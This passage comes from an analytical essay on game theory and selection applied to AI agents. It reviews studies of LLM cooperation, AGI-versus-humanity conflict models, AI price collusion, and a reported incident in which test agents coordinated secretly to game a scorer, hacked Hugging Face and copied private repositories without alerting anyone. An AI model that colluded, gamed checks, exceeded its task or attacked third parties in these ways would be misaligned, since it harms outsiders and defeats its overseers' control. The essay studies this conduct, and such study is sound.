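The researchers then used the average scores to calculate which types would spread, assuming that a type grows whenever it earns more than the population average. In the Coin Game, payoff-maximising agents took over completely. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of only cooperative agents and a population of only deceptive agents were both stable. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation did better in the prisoner's dilemma because tit for tat is easy to write, while a good strategy for the Coin Game has to deal with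 space and movement.

They call these end states approximate program equilibria. But a program equilibrium must withstand every possible program, and the calculation shows only that neither of the other two types could invade. The scores also come from ten runs per pairing with a single model. For designers, the most important finding may be that the same three objectives led to different winners in two games, so a cooperative instruction that survives in one setting may die out in another.

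### Outside enforcement

Agents that cannot bind themselves to a deal may need a third party to enforce it. Fearon describes two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. The threat of retaliation in a later round cannot deter them, because the victim would be dead, but a sheriff could. Even in program equilibrium, someone has to guarantee that the program an agent shows is the program that runs.

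An enforcer changes the payoffs. Suppose the server's operator fines any agent it catches flooding. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an expected fine above 1 removes the fear, because flooding is no longer the better response to an agent that floods. An expected fine above 2 also removes the greed, so cooperating is the better choice whatever the other agent does. If the operator catches half of all floods, a fine above 4 is enough.

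*Artificial Leviathan*, a 2024 simulation by Dai, Zhang and colleagues, explored whether agents would create an enforcer themselves. The researchers gave LLM agents psychological drives and placed them in a world where they had to survive. At first the agents fought without restraint. Later they gave up rights to a single sovereign in return for security, and peaceful cooperation replaced the fighting.

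This is close to what Hobbes predicted for people, perhaps suspiciously so, because models trained on centuries of writing about social contracts might reproduce the theory without the fear that Hobbes described. A useful test would be to change the payoffs so that a sovereign brought no extra security. Agents that still submitted to one would be imitating what they were trained on. The outcome also leaves open who restrains the sovereign, which has its own motives and no enforcer above it.

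### Legal rights as something to lose

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose using existing courts to enforce agreements. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they model a conflict between humanity and an AGI whose goals differ from ours. Each side can either attack, by trying to disempower the other permanently, or leave the other alone.

| | AGI leaves humanity alone | AGI attacks |
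|---|---|---|
| **Humanity leaves the AGI alone** | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| **Humanity attacks** | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

Humanity's payoff is listed first. The payoffs are those of the shared server multiplied by a thousand, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both sides attack. Salib and Goldstein argue that an AGI with the right to own property and make contracts could trade with people. Trade would make peace more valuable to both sides, and an attack would destroy that value.

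In a single round, the gain from trade must be large enough to make peace worth more than the 5,000 from a successful attack. If trade raised the value of peace from 3,000 to 6,000, the game would become a stag hunt, and each side would attack if it thought the other was more than 50% likely to do so. Rights would then remove the motive to attack a peaceful opponent for gain, but either side could still attack out of fear that the other would. An AGI would also have to believe that people will not take its rights away once they feel strong enough, which is a commitment problem for humanity.

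The model makes strong assumptions. One AGI and a united humanity each choose once, at the same time and with full knowledge of the payoffs, and a successful first strike is decisive. The model also applies only to an AGI of moderate power, because a much stronger one might gain little from trade with people and lose little by attacking them. And an AGI that cares about nothing it could own or buy would lose nothing it values if trade ended.

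The objection that best fits this section's theory is that rights could shift the balance of power. An AGI that earns and invests money becomes stronger, so humanity might expect worse terms each year and have reason to attack early, like agent B on the first day. Goldstein's own paper on war strengthens this worry, since he expects AI systems to gain power quickly and in sudden jumps. He recommends capping improvements in their capabilities and giving them a role in democratic institutions. A cap would slow the shift, but AI systems that want to improve would have reason to resist it.

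Contract rights would also help AI agents make binding deals with one another. This would prevent many of the fights described here, but courts would have to decide which deals to enforce, because two sellers could also make a contract to keep prices high.

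## Selection and learning: which behaviour spreads in a population

Evolutionary models assume only that agents behave in different ways and that others copy whatever earns more. Unlike all the explanations so far, they don't start from what agents want, believe or fear, so they can include even agents with no motives. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner relied on these assumptions when they calculated which of their three types of agent would spread.

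The standard formula is the replicator equation:

growth of a strategy's share = x × (f − F)

Here x is the share of the population that uses the strategy, f is what the strategy earns on average, and F is the average for the whole population. The strategy's share grows while f is above F and shrinks while f is below F. A strategy that nobody uses cannot spread, however well it would do, because there is nobody to copy.

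### Hawks and doves

Suppose pairs of agents compete for spare server capacity worth 2. A hawk always fights for it. A dove shares it with another dove and gives way to a hawk. When two hawks fight, one wins the 2 and the other suffers damage of 6, so each hawk's expected payoff is (2 − 6)/2 = −2.

| | Other agent is a hawk | Other agent is a dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk earns** | −2 | 2 |
| **Dove earns** | 0 | 1 |

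If h is the share of hawks, a hawk earns −2h + 2(1 − h) = 2 − 4h on average and a dove earns 1 − h. The first hawk among doves earns 2 while everyone else earns 1, so hawks spread. If they reach half the population, a hawk earns 0 and a dove 0.5, so hawks decline. The two payoffs are equal when 2 − 4h = 1 − h, which gives h = 1/3. The population settles there and everyone earns 2/3 on average, although everyone would earn 1 if all were doves. The difference of 1/3 is damage from fights. One meeting in nine is between two hawks and causes damage of 6, which averages 2/3 per meeting, or 1/3 per agent.

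These payoffs are ranked as in the game of chicken, where an agent gives way if it expects the other to fight. The agents here form no expectations, but the population still settles at the mix of fighting and giving way that would make a calculating agent indifferent between the two. So an observer who finds that a third of agents fight can't conclude that those agents are greedier than the rest.

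Fights become rarer as they become more damaging. With damage of 12, hawks settle at one sixth of the population and everyone earns 5/6. With damage of 1, hawks take over and everyone earns 0.5. A designer who reduces the damage from fighting may therefore get more fights. Protecting agents that give way makes fights rarer instead. If a dove kept 0.5 after yielding to a hawk, hawks would fall from 33% to 29% of the population.

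### Retaliators

A retaliator behaves like a dove until the other agent attacks, then fights back, much as tit for tat does over several rounds. It earns 1 with a dove or another retaliator and −2 with a hawk.

In a population of retaliators, a rare hawk earns −2 while almost everyone else earns 1, so hawks cannot spread. The retaliator is close to being an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that no rare alternative can invade once it is common. It falls short because doves earn exactly what retaliators earn when there are no hawks, so the number of doves can grow by chance. When a hawk appears, doves do better than retaliators because they give way and avoid the damage. Once doves make up more than three quarters of the population, a hawk earns more than 1 and hawks spread.

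Doves benefit when retaliators deter hawks, but only retaliators risk being hurt in the fighting. A small reward for being willing to fight would offset this advantage. If a retaliator got 1.1 and a dove 0.9 when they shared, the doves' share of the population would fall whenever hawks were rare enough.

Retaliators also have difficulty spreading when they are rare. A single retaliator in the settled mixture of hawks and doves earns (1/3)(−2) + (2/3)(1) = 0, less than the 2/3 that the others earn. The same three strategies can therefore produce lasting peace or regular fighting, depending on which were common at the start.

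### Small populations and imperfect copying

The replicator equation treats the population as infinitely large, so luck averages out, but in a population of 12 luck can affect which strategy takes over. If one agent adopts a new strategy that earns exactly as much as the old one, the strategy has a 1 in 12 chance of eventually taking over. A slightly worse strategy can take over too, though less often. Chance would also eventually eliminate either the hawks or the doves, and if the doves disappeared, every remaining agent would earn −2.

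Agents may also copy the wrong neighbour. Under the Fermi rule, a common model of imitation, an agent compares itself with a randomly chosen other and copies it with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β × gap))

where the gap is how much more the other earns and β is the intensity of selection. With a gap of 2 and β = 0.1, the agent copies the better earner only 55% of the time. If every payoff were 100 times larger, it would do so almost always. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, point out that this makes the size of payoffs matter in a way it does not in the replicator equation, where larger payoffs only speed up the same changes.

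### Who does the copying

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) argue that LLM agents meet the three conditions for evolution. The agents vary because they run on different models and prompts. They pass on behaviour, either from one model to its successor or from one agent to another through text. Selection acts on them because users and developers favour agents that do their tasks better.

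Which behaviour spreads depends on the payoff that matters to whoever does the copying. Users who switch to a competitor's model judge by their own results, as do developers who keep the training method behind a successful model. On the shared server, an agent that cared about the other agent gave way to it, though the other was self-interested, and left its own customer with nothing. If that customer then switches agents, concern for others becomes rarer in the population even though no individual agent's motives have changed.

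### Does competition favour selfish AI?

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection will favour agents that act against people's interests. He reasons that competition among companies and militaries may make natural selection a dominant force in AI development, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.

In his main example, companies give their agents goals and limits. One company's agent must never break the law, while another's only has to avoid getting caught. The second agent can do everything the first can and more, so it will generally do better, and less successful companies will copy it. A few careful developers cannot prevent this, because less careful ones will outcompete them. It could happen fast, since a new generation of AI agents might take minutes, while a human generation takes decades.

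*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, uses "selfish" for traits that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. An AI that helps people build more intelligent but less interpretable successors counts as selfish even if it wants nothing for itself. This part of the argument requires no assumption about motives. But Hendrycks also concludes that the most influential agents will have no motivation to cooperate with humans, and selection alone does not establish that. An agent that faithfully serves a ruthless owner and an agent with ambitions of its own spread equally well if they earn the same, and their behaviour would differ only if the owner told them to stop.

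One could reply that people control what is selected for, because they build these agents and decide which ones to keep. Vallinder and Hughes note that genetic evolution is typically blind, whereas cultural evolution often involves selection and design by intelligent agents. Hendrycks anticipates this reply and argues that competition limits the choice, because a company that turns down the most effective agent loses to one that accepts it.

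The reply is strongest when an agent harms the user who chose it. A user who discovers that their agent has deceived them has good reason to replace it. If the agent deceives a supplier or floods a shared server, the user gains and has reason to keep it, so someone else has to penalise the user. A fine large enough to deter a self-interested agent also makes a rule-breaking agent earn less than a compliant one. Users who look only at results will then drop the rule-breaking agent, even if no threat could deter the agent itself.

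Hendrycks thinks the bad outcome could be avoided by designing agents' motivations carefully, constraining their actions and building institutions that encourage cooperation. The main disagreement is over whether people will take these steps when their competitors do not. The vending-machine tests gave mixed results, since greater honesty went with lower earnings in Opus 4.8 but not in GPT-5.5.

### An early test with reputations

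Vallinder and Hughes tested selection on societies of 12 agents that all ran the same model. In each of 12 rounds, the agents met in pairs. One agent in each pair could give up some of its resources, and the other received twice that amount. No pair met twice, so an agent could benefit from generosity only through its reputation. The six richest agents survived to the next generation, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

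Over ten generations, societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents did best, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. The Claude agents developed increasingly complex ways to punish free riders, while the GPT-4o agents became less trusting. Runs of the same model also diverged, depending on the strategies it happened to write first.

In theory, agents that help only those with a good record can keep free riders from spreading if donors know a recipient's record often enough. Here a recipient gains twice what the donor gives up, so donors need to know the record more than half the time. But agents that help everyone can undermine this, as doves undermine retaliators. They do as well as the agents that withhold help from free riders, and once they are common, free riders can return.

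The prompt told the agents to maximise their resources and added that the best-performing half would survive. This gave them a reason to care about their rank, so the experiment did not separate the effects of selection from those of motives.

### Aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, had ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write complete strategies for a prisoner's dilemma of 1,000 rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each model wrote 25 strategies for each combination of three attitudes (aggressive, cooperative and neutral) and three prompt styles. The default prompt described the game, the second also asked the model to criticise and revise its strategy, and the third disguised the game as an everyday situation such as a trade negotiation. ChatGPT-4o then turned all the strategies into code.

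The simulated population had 12 agents, each with an attitude. For every match, an agent drew a strategy at random from its attitude's set. After all the agents had played one another, the simulation chose one to copy, with probability proportional to its total payoff, and the copy replaced a randomly chosen agent. This process repeated until only one attitude remained. Selection therefore acted on attitudes within one model, not on individual strategies or between the two models.

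With ChatGPT-4o and the default prompt, agents earned 3.00 each per round when both were cooperative and 1.81 each when both were aggressive. When a cooperative agent met an aggressive one, the cooperative agent earned 1.55 and the aggressive one 2.09. The choice between the two attitudes is therefore a stag hunt. Aggressive agents earn more on average than cooperative ones only if more than about 78% of the population is aggressive. This calculation leaves out the neutral agents, which behaved much like the cooperative ones.

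Under the replicator equation, aggression would die out from an equal start with four agents of each attitude. In the simulation, with only 12 agents, aggression still took over by chance in 14 of 100 runs. Other runs started with eight aggressive agents, two cooperative and two neutral. All three attitudes initially earn about 1.94 on average in this mix, and aggression won 66% of the runs, almost exactly its initial share of the population. In a very large population with the same shares, cooperative agents would start ahead, by 2.03 to 1.93. They lose that advantage among 12 agents because an agent does not play against itself, so each of the two cooperative agents has only one cooperative partner.

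### Newer models from seven companies

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment in May with four newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and ran each condition 500 times. Zúñiga Bolívar's August follow-up, *Not a Monolith* (2026), covered one model from each of four Chinese laboratories. The table shows how often aggression took over under the default prompt. In the games with errors, each move had a 10% chance of flipping to its opposite. The last column gives the payoff per round in games without errors once everyone is aggressive.

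| Model | Equal start (chance: 33%) | Aggressive majority (chance: 67%) | Aggressive majority, with errors | Payoff if all are aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 14% | 66% | 59% | 1.81 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 36% | 41% | 1.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 12% | 60% | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 24% | 61% | 1.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 36% | 63% | 1.99 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 22% | 52% | 1.02 |
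| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9% | 37% | 75% | 1.34 |
| Qwen3-Max | 1% | 19% | 77% | 1.00 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2% | 17% | 59% | 1.07 |
| GLM-5.1 | 8% | 45% | 72% | 1.75 |

When the population started with equal shares of each attitude and there were no errors, aggression took over less often than chance would predict for every model. The experiment told each model which attitude to adopt, so this result measures how well the model's aggressive strategies did against its cooperative ones. Zúñiga Bolívar calls it a cooperative bias, but it is weak evidence of how peaceful a model is. Qwen3-Max had the lowest rate of takeover because its aggressive strategies never cooperated and earned about 1 per round. Gemini 3.1 Pro's aggressive strategies cooperated with cooperative agents 63% of the time, earned 2.40 from them and took over far more often.

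For the same reason, a takeover by aggressive agents can be fairly harmless. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticised and revised its strategies, aggressive agents won 23% of the runs from an equal start, up from 2%. But a pair of the revised aggressive agents also earned 2.43 each per round, up from 1.00, out of a maximum of 3 for mutual cooperation. Zúñiga Bolívar takes such results as a warning that self-criticism makes aggression more viable, though the behaviour that spread was closer to cautious cooperation than to constant conflict.

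Errors often made more difference than the choice of model. When aggressive agents began in the majority, errors raised the rate of takeovers from 19% to 77% for Qwen3-Max and from 12% to 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Willis and colleagues suggest that errors hide aggression, because a defection might be a mistake, which makes the case for retaliating less clear. But errors also disrupt cooperation between cooperative agents, as they do between two tit-for-tat players. In the 2025 experiment, pairs of cooperative agents written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 2.99 per round without errors and 2.07 with them.

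The two follow-ups mostly agree about how general the cooperative bias is, although their counts differ. In the May paper, cooperative agents won more runs than either other attitude in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt style (the August paper gives this figure as 9). With the Chinese models, they did so in only 6 of 12. But cooperative and neutral agents behave so similarly that which of them wins is close to random. When a different model recoded a tenth of the Chinese models' strategies, the count rose from 6 to 9, while the rate of aggressive takeovers changed by at most 4 percentage points under the default prompt.

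Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the laboratory, not its country, determines how cooperative a model is. The average rate of aggressive takeover was 5% for both the Chinese and the Western models. But the study tested only one model per laboratory, so it cannot separate the laboratory's effect from the model's. Google's two models in the May study differed by 12 points, more than any two of the Chinese models did. The 500 runs also reuse the same 25 strategies per attitude, so averaging over them reduces the effect of chance in copying but not in which strategies a model wrote.

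The conversion to code also complicates comparisons. In May, each company's model coded its own strategies, so poor programming could be mistaken for poor strategy. In August, GPT-5.4 Mini coded all the strategies. *Not a Monolith* attributes the May method to the original experiment too, although Willis and colleagues had used ChatGPT-4o throughout.

### Users who switch models

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) let models compete, which is closer to how a market works. Each of 512 simulated users had an agent that ran Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini and was instructed to be either selfish or collective-minded. As before, the models wrote strategies in advance. After every four games, each user compared results with one other user and could copy that user's model and instruction under the Fermi rule. The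 user then received a new strategy written by that model under that instruction, rather than a copy of the other user's strategy, because people may know which model a competitor uses but rarely know what it does in detail.

The agents played one of three games for 20 rounds. In the public-goods game, contributions were doubled and shared among everyone. In the collective-risk game, everyone received a benefit if at least half the group contributed. In the common-pool game, agents harvested a stock that stayed healthy only if they limited how much they took. The table shows the results after 2,000 generations, averaged over 100 runs. Welfare is 0% at the worst possible total payoff and 100% at the best.

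| Game | Collective-minded users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective-minded users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In groups of 64, selfish instructions dominated every game. Selfish GPT-5.4 Mini alone ended up with 65% of users in the public-goods game and 80% in the collective-risk game. In the two-player experiment, the same model's aggressive strategies almost never took over from an equal start.

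Willis and colleagues explain the effect of group size by selection among groups. If half the users are collective-minded, about one in 16 groups of four contains only collective-minded users, and others may copy them because they do so well. The chance that a group of 64 contains only such users is less than one in ten billion billion. Another, simpler cause in the public-goods game is that users lose more by contributing in a larger group. They get back 0.5 of each unit they contribute in a group of four, but only 0.03 in a group of 64.

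Zúñiga Bolívar notes the tension with the two-player results and wonders whether population size or the method of copying could explain it. Willis and colleagues used the same 512 users and the same copying rule for groups of four and of 64, so neither is needed to explain why cooperation collapsed in large groups. The difficulty of aiming retaliation probably matters more. An agent that stops cooperating in a two-player game hurts only the partner that exploited it, but in a group of 64 it hurts 63 others, most of whom may have done nothing wrong. The agents in the Willis study could see only how many had cooperated, not which ones.

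The simulation leaves out brand loyalty, the trouble of switching and anything else users care about besides payoff. Its users also copy others readily. Under the settings Willis and colleagues chose, a user copies someone who did no better half of the time, and someone who did better by the largest possible margin only 73% of the time. The results depend on the strength of selection, but larger groups also did worse at the other strengths the researchers tried.

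### When only the size of the payoffs changes

A study by Han and colleagues, which first appeared in January 2026, seems to directly contradict the evolutionary prediction. Five models each played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against copies of themselves, for 10,000 games in all. The researchers multiplied all the payoffs by one of ten factors between 0.01 and 1,000, varied the language of the prompt, and told each agent that it was either cooperative or selfish.

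The models' cooperation rates changed with the scale of the payoffs. Grok 4.20's ranged from 27% to 91%, GPT-5.4 Nano's from 44% to 68%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's, which changed least, from 37% to 45%. A player that cares only about payoffs should behave the same at every scale, because multiplying the payoffs leaves the game unchanged.

The researchers compared this with a simulated population of 100 agents that copied one another under the Fermi rule. In the simulation, larger payoffs strengthened selection, and agents that always defect took over. The language models' pooled results moved in the opposite direction. Once payoffs were at least a quarter of their original size, 26% to 31% of the models' games resembled constant defection, compared with 45% to 100% in the simulation.

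This does not refute the evolutionary model, because the experiment included no selection. The language models were fixed and did not copy better earners, and no strategy could die out. Han and colleagues describe the comparison as a contrast between two different things. GPT and Grok also account for most of the pooled trend, while the other language models moved in various directions.

The persona results matter more for selection because users who copy a successful prompt from one model to another may not reproduce the behaviour that made it successful. Qwen3-235B's cooperation rate was 68 percentage points lower when it was told that it was cooperative than when it was told that it was selfish, at all but the two smallest scales. Grok also cooperated less when told that it was cooperative. Willis and colleagues avoided this problem at first by copying the model and the instruction together,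 although mutations could still change one without the other.

### Learning to attack when resources are scarce

A single agent can go through a similar process in reinforcement learning, where it tries different actions and repeats those that bring more reward. For some simple learning rules, the average change in the agent's behaviour follows the replicator equation, with the agent's actions in place of the population's strategies.

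In 2017 the AI company DeepMind used this method in a game called Gathering, described in *Understanding Agent Cooperation*. Two agents earned rewards by collecting apples in a shared space. Each could also fire a beam that briefly removed the other from the game, but firing earned no reward. After thousands of games, the agents had learned to collect apples side by side when there were plenty, and they fired at each other more often when there were fewer.

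An agent gains more by attacking its rival when apples are scarce. Suppose each of two agents can pick at most ten apples a minute. If 20 grow each minute, both can pick at full speed, and firing only wastes time. If six grow, each gets three by sharing, but an agent that has removed its rival can take all six. The agents were rewarded only for collecting apples, and they needed no hostility to learn to attack when apples were scarce.

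At every level of scarcity, agents able to carry out more complex strategies fired more often. In a second game, Wolfpack, which requires close coordination, the same ability led to more cooperation. Greater capability therefore made the agents better at whatever the game rewarded, which was attacking in the first game and hunting together in Wolfpack.

The language-model agents in Masumori and Ikegami's recent survival simulation also attacked when energy was scarce. But they had no chance to learn from repeated games which actions were rewarded, so their behaviour must have come from earlier training or from the prompt. Anthropic's experience with Opus 4.7 is closer to Gathering, because the model's business training contributed to its misconduct.

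If a designer adds apples before training, agents like DeepMind's should not learn to attack. Adding them after training may not help if the agents have stopped learning, because they could keep firing even when it no longer benefits them.

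## When agents cooperate against outsiders: collusion and unsanctioned group action

Agents with cooperative motives can harm people outside the group as easily as selfish agents can. Two sellers that trust each other, keep their promises and never start a price war have solved most of the problems that lead agents to fight, but this leaves their customers worse off. A payoff table for the two sellers doesn't show this harm because it leaves out the buyer.

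### A payoff table with the customers included

Suppose two agents buy the same product wholesale for 10 a unit, and each can resell it for 12 or 16. Forty customers would each pay up to 18 for one unit, and another forty would pay up to 14. Customers buy from the cheaper seller, or split evenly between the two if the prices are equal. A customer who values the product at 18 and pays 12 gains 6.

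| | Sellers' profits | Customers' total gain | Everyone's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 16 | 120, 120 | 80 | 320 |
| One charges 12, the other 16 | 160, 0 | 320 | 480 |
| Both charge 12 | 80, 80 | 320 | 480 |

For the sellers this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which charging 16 is the cooperative choice. If both raise their price from 12 to 16, they earn 80 more between them and the customers lose 240. The customers lose this much because forty of them pay 4 more each, and the other forty, who would have gained 2 each, no longer buy.

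Self-interested sellers can hold the price at 16 by threatening to charge 12 permanently after any price cut. The threat works if the chance of another round is at least 0.5, by the earlier formula for grim trigger. Sellers that care enough about each other don't need the threat. If each gives the other's profit a weight above one third, neither wants to undercut a rival that charges 16.

Concern for the customers has the opposite effect. If a seller values one unit of the customers' gain at c units of its own profit, it prefers that both charge 12 when 80 + 320c is greater than 120 + 80c, or when c is above one sixth. To predict whether altruistic agents will collude, a modeller therefore needs to know whom they care about.

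### Programs that learned to punish price cuts

Sellers can keep prices high without talking to each other or knowing what a cartel is. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed this with simple learning programs that set prices in a simulated market. Each program estimated the long-run profit from every price it could set, given the prices in the previous round. It usually chose the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tried another, and updated its estimates from the profit it made. The programs could not communicate, yet they usually settled on prices well above the competitive level.

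High prices alone could have meant that the programs had failed to learn to undercut each other. To check, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and then both gradually returned to the earlier level. So the programs had learned to retaliate and then to forgive, much like the strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemmas.

Whether punishment deters undercutting depends on how long it lasts. In the example above, a seller that undercuts its rival gains 40 immediately, then loses 40 in each later round when both charge 12. One round of punishment would at most cancel the gain. Two rounds deter undercutting if the chance of each further round is above about 62%.

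These programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this in a market that hardly changed, and few real sellers could sustain that much trial and error. An LLM agent may not need any trial and error, because its training text contains many accounts of price wars and cartels.

### Language models that agree on a price

Anthropic's pricing game of August 2026 suggests that current agents can collude without first having to learn how. The researchers placed three to eight agents in a market where all had the same wholesale price and each had the goal of maximising its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they started to collude almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by round 3. In the first round, one agent warned the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which part of the market.

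Collusion should be harder with more sellers, because each gets a smaller share of the high-price profit while a seller that undercuts the rest can still take the whole market. With the numbers above, collusion requires at least a 75% chance of another round for three sellers and about 93% for eight. Comparing groups of different sizes would be a good test of whether the agents respond to this incentive, but Anthropic's post does not do so.

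The agents also matched each other's prices to the penny when they could not communicate directly and could see only a public board of listings. Anthropic counts this as collusion too. But identical prices alone are weak evidence of collusion, since sellers with equal costs also end up at the same price when they compete fiercely. Settling the question would require knowing how far the price stayed above the wholesale level, and whether the agents punished a seller that cut its price, as Calvano and colleagues' programs did.

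Similarity between the agents, which Anthropic blames for the flooded job queues, could also lead them all to the same high price without any threat or agreement. But similarity does not always help them. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, Anthropic's agents settled on one strategy and all defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their earnings. The remedy for high prices would depend on the cause. Running sellers on different models might stop them from matching prices by accident, but it would do little against agents that understand why a price war is bad for them. Closing the private channel would make an explicit agreement harder, but it would not prevent high prices that arise without one.

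Self-interest is enough to explain these results, as it is for the cartels in Vending-Bench Arena. The next case is harder to explain that way because some agents gave up their own chances for the sake of the group.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone on its own task. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report states that the agents gained control of parts of the company's production systems and copied four private code repositories.

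Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' messages and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They counted more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Most of the agents that used the message board had received a task that, by accident, could not be solved in the intended way. These agents looked for another way to pass, and because a general method of cheating would help all of them, they divided up the search.

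The group soon became organised. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and agents that received assignments often passed parts of them on. The agents also developed rules for who could change a shared resource and how others could object. In one case, an agent announced a plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search. After one agent's first success there on July 11, the share of agents on the board taking part rose quickly from about 20% to more than 90%. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents' main aim was to find out how the automatic scorer worked, and that stealing solutions mattered less. They had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and each of the 100 could be assigned several motives.

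| Motive | Agents, of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or access rights | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

OpenAI describes the agents' actions as an unintended byproduct of trying to solve the tests, and puts more weight on their hope that Hugging Face might host solutions. Both accounts attribute the attack to the agents' efforts to pass a test, and neither reports any hostility towards Hugging Face. Like the customers' losses in the pricing example, Hugging Face's losses had no bearing on the agents' goal.

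The agents did not need the attack to pass the test, because they had already worked out the answers. But they believed that the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. This belief kept hundreds of agents cooperating to get past the check they expected. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

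Many agents knew the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out. Ethical concerns otherwise changed little and were sometimes oddly selective. One agent vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it would manipulate a real person, even though the agents would have sent the email from a system they had broken into. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

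### The agent that gave up its run

Some of the group's experiments could succeed only if an agent risked its own task. For example, an agent might end its run early so that the others could learn something about the scorer. That agent would not see the result, and nobody could repay it.

One such agent, whose name began with EARLY, still had a very large budget left when the others recruited it. It worried about forfeiting its own chance, but the others urged it to sacrifice itself at once and it gave in, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Wijk and colleagues could not determine how the experiment ended.

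The agent thought its chance of passing was near zero because it had already seen the answer to its task and expected the scorer to disqualify it. This belief makes the sacrifice much easier to justify. Suppose the experiment would raise the chance of passing by 0.1 percentage points for each of 300 other agents, for an expected total of 0.3 extra passes. If the agent puts its own chance at 2%, it should agree to the sacrifice as long as α, the weight it gives each other agent's success relative to its own, is above 0.02/0.3, or one fifteenth. If it puts its own chance at 50%, α would have to be above 1.67, so it would have to care more about each of the others than about itself.

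Behavior that looks like great devotion may require only slight concern for others and a mistaken belief that there is little to lose. OpenAI did not run the check, so the agent's real chance of passing was probably high.

The recruiters seem to have understood this logic. They looked for agents with little budget left. When one agent promised to take part and then tried to put it off, they told it that it had nothing to lose and that the information would save hundreds. The agent reasoned that its "gut" was against throwing away the rest of its budget, but that fairness and the benefit to the whole group favoured going ahead. It appears to have decided to honour its promise, although Wijk and colleagues did not confirm that it did.

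The agent that first proposed this kind of experiment was less willing. It prepared a riskier version for the end of its own run, but removed it minutes before submitting its answer because it estimated that the risk of failing its task outweighed the likely benefit.

### Why did they help one another?

Each agent's wish to pass its own test explains why agents searched for a way to cheat and why 97 of the 100 sampled agents wanted to know about the scorer. It also fits the agent that withdrew its experiment. It does not explain why some agents shared findings they could not use themselves, or left something for others to read after their own runs had ended. Wijk and colleagues saw few explicit trades and no clear free-riding.

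The lack of free-riding is less remarkable than it sounds, because an agent can share a finding just by posting a message, whereas a contributor in a public-goods game loses money. Experiments that required a sacrifice from the agent are better evidence that agents gave weight to something beyond their own success, but they were much rarer than ordinary messages.

Training to work under another agent could supply the missing motive. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson's analysis for the Cooperative AI Foundation, reports that OpenAI considers such training an important reason the agents deferred to one another. An agent that has learned to carry out a lead agent's assignments may also act on any message that resembles an assignment. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model trained in persistence and in collaboration with other agents. But only a quarter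 of the sampled agents cited an assignment as a reason to join the attack, so obedience explains some of the sacrifices better than it explains the attack as a whole.

The remark about "peers doing it" suggests a looser kind of deference, in which an agent treats what others do as permission. The jump in participation to over 90% seems to support this. However, Anderson notes that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the group was self-selected. Nearly all the agents were also copies of one model, and many might have joined once they learned the attack was possible, even if no others had. Researchers could test whether the others' participation mattered by giving fresh copies the same technical information and telling only some of them that hundreds of others had already joined.

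In i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026), Or Rubin, a sociology researcher at Tel Aviv University, suggests a third explanation, that the agents may have absorbed examples of solidarity and self-sacrifice from human writing. He also lists a trained tendency to please and rewards for shared success, and treats all three as hypotheses. The agents did use words like "altruistic" and "fairness" in their reasoning. But models that learned solidarity from human writing should also have absorbed a great deal about whistleblowers, and no agent reported the attack.

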